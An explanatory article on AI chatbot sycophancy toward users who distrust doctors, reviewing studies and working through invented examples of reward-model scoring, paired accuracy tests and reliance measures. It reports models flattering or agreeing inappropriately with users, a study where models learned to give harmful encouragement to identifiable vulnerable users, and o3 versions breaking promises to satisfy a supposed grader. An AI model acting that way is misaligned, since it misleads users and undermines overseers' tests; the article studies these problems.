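Cheng and colleagues found that participants who considered the advisor more objective were more affected by its endorsement. Someone who turns to a chatbot because it seems more neutral than a doctor might therefore be more easily persuaded when it agrees with them. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity instead of randomly assigning it, so participants may have considered the advisor objective because it agreed with them.

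Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political beliefs in three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, gives the sample sizes as 1,083, 1,019 and 1,183. Participants discussed topics such as gun control with a chatbot instructed to either validate or challenge their views, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs.

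The effects on beliefs were small. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

Participants preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the challenging ones highly biased. A person who already distrusts health officials could take a chatbot's disagreement as a sign that it sides with the officials. In the third experiment, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot might therefore stay friendly without misleading people if it gives them the facts on both sides.

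Ordinary chatbots can affect confidence too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. The 105 participants who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average, a small effect (d = 0.24). The paper argues that a sycophantic chatbot picks examples that fit the user's theory, so the user never sees the ones that would disprove it. A list of heartburn symptoms could mislead the man with chest pain in this way, even if every item is true.

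There is no evidence that distrustful participants reacted differently. Cheng and colleagues checked traits such as demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and found none that significantly changed how much endorsement raised trust or the intention to return. Neither team reported a comparison between people who trust doctors, officials or experts and people who don't.

### A worked example of a distrustful minority

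An invented example shows how a minority could change what a chatbot learns. Raters choose between a correct answer and an agreeable wrong one. Suppose 16% of them are distrustful, the share of US adults who told KFF in May 2026 that they had no provider they trusted. They prefer the agreeable wrong answer 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 45% of the time. The share of all choices that go to the wrong answer is:

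0.16 × 0.80 + 0.84 × 0.45 = 0.506

Most raters lean towards the correct answer, but the wrong one wins overall, by 50.6% to 49.4%.

Many reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts preferences into scores. If people prefer one answer to another with probability *p*, the gap between the two scores is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Across all raters, the gap is ln(0.506 / 0.494) = 0.024 in favour of the wrong answer. Without the distrustful minority, it would be 0.20 in favour of the correct one. If the reward model learned the minority's preferences separately, their gap would be ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39 in favour of the wrong answer.

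A chatbot that always gave the highest-scoring answer would be wrong every time, even though the gap is only 0.024 and raters were almost evenly split. Developers usually prevent such extremes by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version of this method, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time. It also shows the results if the distrustful minority prefers agreement less strongly.

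| How often the minority prefers the wrong answer | Pooled preference for it | Pooled gap | Wrong answers to everyone, with pooled scores | Separate gap for the minority | Wrong answers to the minority, with separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, like everyone else | 45.0% | −0.20 | 12% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 60% | 47.4% | −0.10 | 26% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 80% | 50.6% | 0.024 | 56% | 1.39 | Over 99.9% |

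With pooled scores, the minority's preferences affect the answers everyone gets. In the bottom row, trusting users get the wrong answer 56% of the time, compared with 12% if the minority shared their preferences. With separate scores, trusting users would return to 12%, while distrustful users would almost always get the wrong answer. Across all users, the share of wrong answers would fall from 56% to 26% (0.16 × 100% + 0.84 × 12%). A developer who looked only at the average would think personalisation had reduced sycophancy.

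The 80% figure is an assumption, and no study has measured the real one. It could be too high, since conspiracy believers gave good ratings to a chatbot that also presented mainstream views. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the other raters' preferences. If they preferred the wrong answer 44% of the time instead of 45%, the pooled preference for it would fall to 49.8% and the correct answer would score higher.

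The pooled preference also depends on who rates the answers. If distrustful users rated answers twice as often as others, they would provide 28% of the ratings, and the pooled preference for the wrong answer would rise to 54.7%. Distrustful users would have little influence if the developer relied on paid raters, few of whom were distrustful.

### Personalisation and memory

To treat distrustful users differently, a chatbot needs some sign of which users they are, and its memory can supply one. If a user has complained about greedy doctors for months, a stored profile may include those complaints whenever he asks about a symptom.

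In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement, for example to use drugs. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background information and give them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the change. The background information described the vulnerable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which is a clearer signal than most real conversations would give. Still, the result resembles the case of separate scores in the worked example.

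Giving a model personal information about the user can also increase agreement, without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if it endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so extra text alone can't explain the result.

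MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* similarly reports that information from earlier interactions made four out of five models more agreeable, and that a condensed user profile had the largest effect. The models mirrored users' beliefs more only if they could accurately infer those beliefs from the conversation.

Companies have good reasons to personalise chatbots anyway. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality could not suit them all. But a chatbot can adapt its tone to a user without changing the facts it gives.

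### Tests that vary the user

Of these tests, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comes closest to varying distrust, because it compares users who seemed more or less open to disagreement. The table shows the average rate of inappropriate agreement across the 14 models, with no personal context and after a long conversation that matched the user.

| User's openness to disagreement | No personal context | After a matching conversation |
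|---|---|---|
| Low | 34.2% | 34.3% |
| Medium | 16.6% | 18.8% |
| High | 14.0% | 16.8% |

Models agreed inappropriately more than twice as often with users who seemed closed to disagreement as with users who seemed open to it. A matching conversation did not widen this gap and, if anything, slightly increased agreement with the more open users.

The gap may overstate the effect of openness. The researchers did not take one message and change only how open the user sounded, so the messages may have differed in other ways. The AI grader also used the openness labels when it judged whether agreement was appropriate.

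Openness to correction also differs from trust. A woman who distrusts her hospital may sincerely want to know if she is wrong, and a man who trusts his doctor may still refuse to hear criticism of his diet. The choice of model mattered more than the user's openness. Without personal context, sycophancy rates ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models.

*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested whether models would give in to users who pushed an incorrect medical claim and said they were physicians, nurses, medical students or laypeople. In conversations with several turns, the odds that a model gave in were 2.62 times as high for users who claimed to be physicians as for those who said they were laypeople. People who distrust doctors are unlikely to claim professional authority. Persistence may matter more for them, since models gave in 2.8 times as often in longer conversations as in single exchanges.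 Fabricated evidence made models more likely to give in when it was part of the first question, but less likely when the user produced it later as a challenge.

*CLINIC* (2025), a set of health tests in several languages, includes anti-vaccine claims from supposed doctors and laypeople. In its examples, the doctor says that vaccines are only 50% effective, while the layperson has heard that they don't work at all. Because the speaker and the claim both change, either could explain a difference between a model's answers. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) varies patients' beliefs about their diagnosis. Neither design isolates the effect of distrust. A direct test would ask a model the same question with and without a sentence such as "I don't trust doctors".

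### Reasons to expect a small effect

Distrustful users may do little to push models further toward agreement, because most people already like it. If the trusting majority in the worked example preferred the agreeable wrong answer 60% of the time instead of 45%, the chatbot would give that answer 98% of the time even without the distrustful minority, and more than 99% with them. The minority matters most when everyone else has little preference either way.

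Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had compared chatbot answers. Overall, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but the gap varied. In ratings by crowd workers, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, they were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, so much of it was harmless.

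There were exceptions. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, but Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user seemed closed to disagreement. This is consistent with the worked example's assumption that some people like agreement more than others do, but the datasets don't record whom those people distrusted.

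Preference training may also be a smaller cause of sycophancy than many researchers assume. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. The models had learned this behaviour from ordinary text and example answers. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

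Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Some forms increased during reinforcement learning, but the researchers argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have removed it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence of an increase is mostly observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward signal from that of the training method.

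The results from Yang and colleagues make it less likely that distrustful users have a large effect on models' agreement, but they don't rule it out. The study used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and did not test the effect of adding ratings from millions of users, as OpenAI did. One of the largest increases in agreement with users' opinions, from 82% to 94% in one model, also came after preference training, during a final stage that rewards checkable answers.

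User feedback can also make models more accurate. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that models fixed specific problems in their answers significantly more often when they had users' feedback. AI judges often failed to recognise the improved answers. A developer who ignored user feedback to avoid sycophancy would lose these corrections.

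Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports an argument by the data editor of the *Financial Times* that chatbots, unlike social media, may even move people towards expert opinion overall. A chatbot could flatter people about their quarrels and still correct them about vaccines.

Developers now have more reason to check for sycophancy before releasing a model. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block launches over behavioural problems, even if users liked the new model.

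But a chatbot might learn to pass such tests without becoming more honest with users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They report using invented documents to change what the models believed their grader would reward. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task, a late version broke an explicit promise in order to finish it 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty, the rate was 9%. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the grader's supposed reward had a larger effect on the model's behaviour later in training.

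These experiments concerned automated graders, not users, and OpenAI did not release these versions as products. The experiments don't show that models flatter distrustful people, but they give developers a reason to look for sycophancy in ordinary conversations, where a model has fewer cues that it is being graded.

### The developer's dilemma

If a chatbot keeps telling the man with chest pain to go to hospital, he may switch to one that says he has heartburn. The developer would lose a user, and he would get worse advice. A developer could therefore argue that a chatbot should be somewhat agreeable so that distrustful people keep using it and getting accurate information, but this argument fails if the chatbot has to stop giving accurate information to keep them.

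Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem of sycophancy, because people like sycophantic models and developers benefit when users return. They suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before release. If the same limits applied to every developer, an honest developer would be at less risk of losing users to a rival with a more agreeable model.

Results from Rathje and colleagues suggest another option, which is for the model to be friendly toward the user but firm about the facts. This may be hard to train. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

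Whether the dilemma is real depends on what distrustful users do after a chatbot contradicts them, and there is little evidence on this. Developers could collect some in the trials they already run. They could ask volunteers how much they trust doctors and officials, randomly assign them a more or less agreeable version at least a week later, and record who still uses the chatbot after 30 days.

Suppose 80% of both trusting and distrustful people keep using the agreeable version, while 78% of trusting people and 73% of distrustful people keep using the less agreeable one. The drop is then 5 percentage points larger among distrustful people. The developer would need about 2,200 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If 16% of users are distrustful, it would have to survey roughly 27,000 people to find enough of them, which is feasible for a large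 company but difficult for most university researchers.

Even then, people who stop using a chatbot may not have switched to a rival. The man may stop asking about his chest pain because he got treatment at a hospital. Researchers would need volunteers who share their use of several chatbots, to see whether they put the same question to a rival soon after an unwelcome answer. Researchers should also ask whether these volunteers saw a doctor.

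The same data would show how much of the commercial pressure to agree comes from distrustful users. In the example, the less agreeable version loses 7% of distrustful users and 2% of trusting ones. Trusting users still account for 60% of the departures because they make up 84% of all users (0.84 × 2% = 1.7% of all users, compared with 0.16 × 7% = 1.1%). Most of the pressure would therefore come from trusting users, even though distrustful users would be more than three times as likely to leave.

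## Building and checking an AI advisor for people who distrust experts

A good AI advisor for the man with chest pain would get him to hospital if he were having a heart attack, but leave him able to reject its advice when it was wrong. If a developer simply persuaded him to trust chatbots more, he would follow more of the advisor's correct advice but also more of its mistakes, and he no longer consults a doctor who might catch them. The aim is therefore for distrustful users to follow advice when it is right and question it when it is wrong, even if their general trust in AI stays the same.

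### Evidence that AI can correct false beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that AI can change the minds of people who doubt official accounts. In two experiments, Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described the theory and their evidence for it, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo that lasted about eight minutes. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI. In the treatment group, the AI argued against the theory and responded to the participant's evidence. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated subject, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

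Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Among participants who discussed their theory, belief fell by about a fifth. In the first experiment, it had not significantly recovered at follow-ups 10 days and two months later.

The original analysis contained errors. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding mistake added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students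 had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues also found a reduction with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, found no such change. In the study, 15 people discussed alleged fraud in the 2020 US presidential election with ChatGPT, and 10 discussed the best genre of music. The median change in belief was zero in both groups. But the study was too small to contradict the larger ones. Costello and colleagues had measured an effect of 0.82 standard deviations on beliefs about fraud in the same election, and a study with groups of 15 and 10 would detect an effect of that size only about half the time. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello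 and colleagues) also reports that tailored AI conversations reduced election denial.

The results are less encouraging for people who distrust institutions most. When Costello and colleagues tested many personal characteristics together, only trust in generative AI and in institutions consistently changed the effect, and people with less of either changed their beliefs less. The conversation still seemed to reduce belief in every subgroup, by an estimated 6.6 to 20.5 points. But the researchers paid people to take part, and doubt that many committed believers would start such a conversation on their own.

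### Whether people change their minds because AI seems neutral

If people listen to an AI because they think it has no agenda, the same arguments should be less persuasive when they seem to come from a human. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. GPT-4o argued against a belief each participant held. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in other poorly supported claims by 5 points. The label made no significant difference. In the "expert" group, 45% of participants clearly thought they had talked to a human and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

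Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that a chatbot reduced belief more when it was labelled as human. They recruited 554 people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, a group much closer to the distrustful patients in question. Participants debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4. Their belief in the theory fell by 7 points when they knew it was an AI and by 13 points when they thought it was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

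The researchers excluded 87 people in the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a human. The people who remained could have been easier to persuade. But even if none of those 87 had changed their minds at all, the group's average drop would have been about 9 points, still slightly more than with the AI label.

These results count against neutrality as the main cause, since the arguments worked without an AI label. Participants in the study by Ballot and colleagues considered the AI less neutral than the supposed human. The 1,059 adults in a German experiment published in 2026 also considered a human scientist more objective than a chatbot that gave the same information about sunscreen. Neutrality may still matter, because people who considered their debating partner more neutral changed their beliefs more. However, Ballot and colleagues measured perceived neutrality after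 the debate, so participants may have called the partner neutral because they already found the arguments convincing.

None of these experiments compared an AI with a source that participants distrusted. The same arguments might have failed if they had seemed to come from a doctor whom participants suspected of greed, instead of an unnamed expert or a trainee social worker. Distrustful people could therefore still prefer an AI because it seems neutral. According to *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin's team plans to test an AI that it presents as a low-trust source.

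### Conversations about vaccines

Four trials of chatbots that discuss vaccines come closer to the decisions an AI advisor would influence, and most found weaker effects. Hornsey, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, asked 743 vaccine-skeptical people to talk to ChatGPT or read a fact sheet. The other three trials were about vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes several cancers. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, studied 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a trial with 7,368 Americans, some of whom did not yet have children. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*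 reports a trial in which parents in China had access to a chatbot for two weeks.

| Trial | Result with the chatbot | Result with the alternative | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornsey and colleagues | Intention to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine fell by 4.3% | Fact sheet: weaker effects, under 1.9% | Effect had diminished after a month |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Intention to vaccinate rose by 0.48 standard deviations, or 0.33 with short, conversational messages | Official health materials: rose by 0.53 | Only the official materials still had an effect after 45 days (0.17) |
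| *Personalized AI Dialogues* | Intention rose by 9.7 points out of 100 for sons and 7.7 for daughters | CDC brochure: rose by 8.0 and 5.5 | – |
| *A vaccine chatbot intervention* | 7.1% of daughters got the vaccine or an appointment | Usual care: 1.8% | – |

In the two HPV trials that compared a chatbot with good official written material, the chatbot did no better. Scheffler's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* quotes a researcher on the Sehgal trial as saying that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test". Of the four trials, only the Chinese one showed a change in behaviour, but it compared the chatbot with usual care, and parents could use the chatbot for much longer.

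Hornsey and colleagues found that ChatGPT had only a limited effect on people who mistrusted institutions. It worked best for people worried about whether vaccines are effective. This may be because evidence can answer a doubt about effectiveness more easily than a suspicion that the people who collected the evidence are lying.

Distrustful people may also leave before the advice can help them. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, 11% of parents assigned to a chatbot started the session but left before the final question about vaccination, compared with 3% in the other groups. Parents who did not finish were slightly more hesitant about vaccines than those who did. Evaluators should count these people, since counting only completed conversations will make the advisor look more effective than it is.

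### Design choices and the evidence for them

The best-supported design choice is to have the advisor give specific evidence. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conspiracy conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts make the conversations persuasive. Warmth may matter less. Sehgal and colleagues found that conversations centred on empathy were associated with lower intentions to vaccinate, and those that cited outside confirmation with higher intentions. This finding is tentative because the parents' own replies shaped the conversations.

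Evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing, so users need a way to check the answer. A developer could link each important claim to its source and include at least one source from outside the distrusted institution. For example, someone who thinks the CDC hides vaccine injuries could look at data from another country's health service. The trials described here did not test whether independent sources help distrustful people in particular.

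Acknowledging an institution's real failures should make an advisor more credible to people who know about them, but the evidence is indirect. Conspiracy believers gave high ratings to a chatbot that presented their side along with the opposing one, though that design risked making false claims seem as credible as true ones. An advisor can avoid this by separating the true part of a suspicion from the false part. If the man with chest pain says that doctors order tests for money, it could agree that fees can encourage unnecessary tests and explain that his symptoms are a reason to get tested.

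An advisor should also avoid talking people out of suspicions that are true. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of mind-control experiments. Talking with the AI did not significantly reduce their belief, and this effect differed significantly from the one on false theories. But the group was only about two dozen people, and the margin of error was very wide, from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

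Counterintuitive advice needs more explanation than advice that people expect. Landrum and colleagues found that surprising advice lost credibility whether a nurse or an AI gave it, but they did not test whether an explanation would restore its credibility. An advisor that contradicts the man's own diagnosis could explain, for instance, that pressure spreading to the arm is more typical of a heart problem than of reflux. He could then check whether he has that symptom, which he couldn't do if told only that chest pain can be serious.

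General warnings about uncertainty do little. The German researchers who compared a chatbot with a scientist also showed 508 adults a chatbot's accurate answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some participants first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy they considered the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. More than half failed a check on whether they remembered the disclaimer, but excluding them did not change the result.

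Even if the disclaimer had worked, it would have lowered trust in correct answers. A more useful statement of uncertainty would vary with the question. For example, the advisor could say it is confident that the man needs an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) but can't tell from a description whether he is having a heart attack. A developer should check that such statements make users more cautious mainly when the advisor is wrong.

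Users are entitled to know who operates an AI advisor, but telling them can make its advice less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some were first warned that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. The conversation corrected misconceptions 28% less among these participants than among those who read no warning. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more, rather than ignoring the AI.

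Almost three-quarters of the effect remained after this deliberately hostile message, so a plain statement of who runs an advisor and who pays for it would probably reduce the effect less. The reduction may be larger among people who already distrust the operator. *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention* (Lan, Zhu and Cheng, 2026) surveyed opinions of a World Health Organization chatbot. People who thought the chatbot competent also tended to think the organisation was committed to dialogue with the public, but either opinion could have influenced the other.

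Referral is the hardest choice, because an advisor will sometimes have to send people to a clinician they don't trust. The Chinese trial suggests that referral can work. During the two weeks, 49.1% of parents given the chatbot consulted a health professional about the HPV vaccine, compared with 17.6% of parents without it. The researchers did not select these parents for distrust, so a person who avoids doctors may react differently. For problems that can wait, the advisor could offer that person a choice of a pharmacist, a nurse's telephone line or a second doctor. If the person may be having a heart attack, the advisor should say plainly that only a hospital can do the necessary tests.

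A referral can also go wrong if the doctor contradicts the AI. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people consulted "Dr. Alex", a doctor simulated by AI, and learned whether a chatbot agreed with the doctor's recommendation. Disagreement made the doctor seem lazier and the medical question seem more uncertain, but only to people who found Dr. Alex humanlike. Uncertainty rose most among those who believed machines are more accurate and objective than people.

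The researchers suggest that doctors explain why an AI might disagree with them, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients. An AI advisor could also prepare users for such disagreement before the conversation ends. It could tell the man that the hospital may find reflux, and that this would not mean the doctor was careless or the trip was a waste of time.

### Checking whether distrust changes the answers

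Before testing an advisor on people, a developer can check whether it gives worse answers to users who express distrust. The test compares two versions of the same question:

1. Independent clinicians write questions and agree on the correct answers.
2. The developer asks each question in two new conversations, once on its own and once after a sentence such as "I don't trust doctors".
3. The developer removes any mention of distrust from the answers, and clinicians grade them without knowing which version they came from.
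4. The developer counts how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

The added sentence must not change the correct answer. "I refuse to see a doctor" might, because the best advice for someone who will stay at home could include what to watch for overnight. The developer should also test an irrelevant sentence of the same length, since any extra text might change the model's answer.

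In a hypothetical test of 400 pairs, the advisor is right 92% of the time without the statement of distrust and 86% of the time with it.

| | Right with distrust | Wrong with distrust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without distrust | 338 | 30 | 368 |
| Wrong without distrust | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Total | 344 | 56 | 400 |

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 36 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. If distrust made no difference, these should split about evenly between the two directions. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

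(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 576 / 36 = 16

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 in 5% of runs, but a value of 16 or more in only about one run in 16,000. The drop in accuracy is almost certainly real, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 9 percentage points. If the developer had compared the two percentages as if they came from different sets of questions, the statistic would have been only about 7.4.

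Models can give different answers to the same prompt, but random changes should go in both directions equally often, so they are very unlikely to produce a split of 30 to 6. Reusing questions is a bigger problem. If the 400 pairs came from 100 questions, each used with four statements of distrust, the results for the same question would tend to agree, and the test would overstate the evidence. The developer should then calculate the uncertainty across the 100 questions rather than the 400 pairs.

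Someone should also read the 30 answers that turned wrong. Answers that wrongly reassure people who dislike doctors would suggest sycophancy, while answers that send everyone to hospital would suggest excessive caution. These errors need different corrections, and a missed heart attack matters more than an unnecessary visit to a pharmacist. Even if none of the 400 answers became dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or one in 133.

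The test should include longer conversations as well as single questions, because models are more likely to give in during longer ones. The simulated user could reject the first answer, or mention distrust several messages before the medical question. If the advisor has a memory, the statement of distrust could come from a stored profile. The test should also cover distrust of experts' motives, of their competence and of government agencies separately, since a model may handle one well and another badly.

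### Checking how distrustful people use the advice

Even if a model passes this test, users might reject its correct answers or accept its errors. The developer therefore has to measure the two reliance rates separately for distrustful and trusting users: how often they adopt correct advice, and how often they keep their own correct answer when the advice is wrong. Measuring the second rate requires giving participants some wrong advice, so the questions should be low-stakes, and participants should see the correct answers before they leave.

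In another invented example, a developer compares the current advisor with two new versions, one with a warmer tone and one that links its claims to evidence users can check.

| Version | Users | Adopted correct advice | Kept their own correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Distrustful | 50% | 70% |
| Current | Trusting | 65% | 70% |
| Warmer tone | Distrustful | 70% | 50% |
| Warmer tone | Trusting | 70% | 70% |
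| Checkable evidence | Distrustful | 65% | 72% |
| Checkable evidence | Trusting | 70% | 72% |

Distrustful users have become less able to resist the warmer version's errors, which suggests that they simply trust it more. A developer who measures only how often people take correct advice would miss this and rate the warmer version best. If distrustful users make up 16% of users and contribute cases in proportion, the overall share who keep their own correct answer falls by only about 3 points, from 70% to 67%, so a developer could easily overlook the 20-point fall among distrustful users. The version with checkable evidence comes closer to the aim because distrustful users accept more good advice without accepting more bad advice.

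To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50%, the developer would need, for each version, about 93 cases in which a distrustful user was right and the advisor was wrong. The developer would need more if each person contributed several cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

The results of the two tests also have to be read together, because distrustful users could come to more harm even if they were no more likely to follow a wrong answer. In the paired test, the advisor was wrong 8% of the time without a statement of distrust and 14% with one. If all users followed half of the wrong answers they received, people who expressed distrust would follow seven wrong answers in every 100 questions, and others would follow four.

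### Whether persuading distrustful people is manipulation

Even an accurate advisor might manipulate people. Costello and colleagues instructed their AI to "very effectively persuade" participants. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 of its sampled claims as true and one as misleading, but an AI can mislead with true claims by leaving out inconvenient ones. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* shows that models can also argue people into false beliefs.

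One reply is that evidence, unlike flattery or deception, leaves people free to judge for themselves. This is convincing only if the advisor also presents evidence against its own recommendation. Developers should therefore instruct it to answer questions accurately, including the known risks of a treatment, rather than to pursue a target such as more vaccinations. Publishing these instructions would let outsiders check them. Costello and colleagues suggest that disclosing an AI's instructions and labelling its sources could encourage people to use it.

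Disclosing that an advisor is an AI can make it less persuasive. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the human label nearly doubled the effect, so a health agency could change more minds by pretending its chatbot was a person. It should not, because anyone who discovered the deception would have a good new reason to distrust the agency. Larson and Lin, in *Generative artificial intelligence can have a role in combating vaccine hesitancy*, similarly support using AI to build trust in vaccines if organisations deploy it ethically.

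A deeper objection is that the distrust may be justified. Conway describes a theory that mistrust of official sources often begins with real or perceived betrayals. A woman whose doctor ignored her symptoms for years has good reason to distrust that doctor, and an advisor that restored her trust could send her back to the same poor care.

An advisor can correct a false claim about medicine without defending medical institutions. The woman can learn that a vaccine is safe and still avoid the doctor who dismissed her. The paired test also needs this distinction. If every correct answer came from a health agency's official position, an advisor that repeated the agency's mistakes would get a perfect score. The test should therefore include cases in which an institution was wrong and the suspicious person was right, and the correct answers should be based on the underlying evidence. Where experts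 reasonably disagree, graders should reward an answer that describes the disagreement.

Some disputes will remain, because somebody has to choose the graders and decide which evidence counts. A developer could ask patients who distrust the health system to help choose the questions, and publish the questions with the reasons for each answer. These patients could point out failures that clinicians had overlooked, though they could not overrule medical facts. If the man with chest pain really has paid for unnecessary tests, a good advisor would acknowledge that, explain why this pain still needs a test tonight, and offer to help him dispute the bill later.
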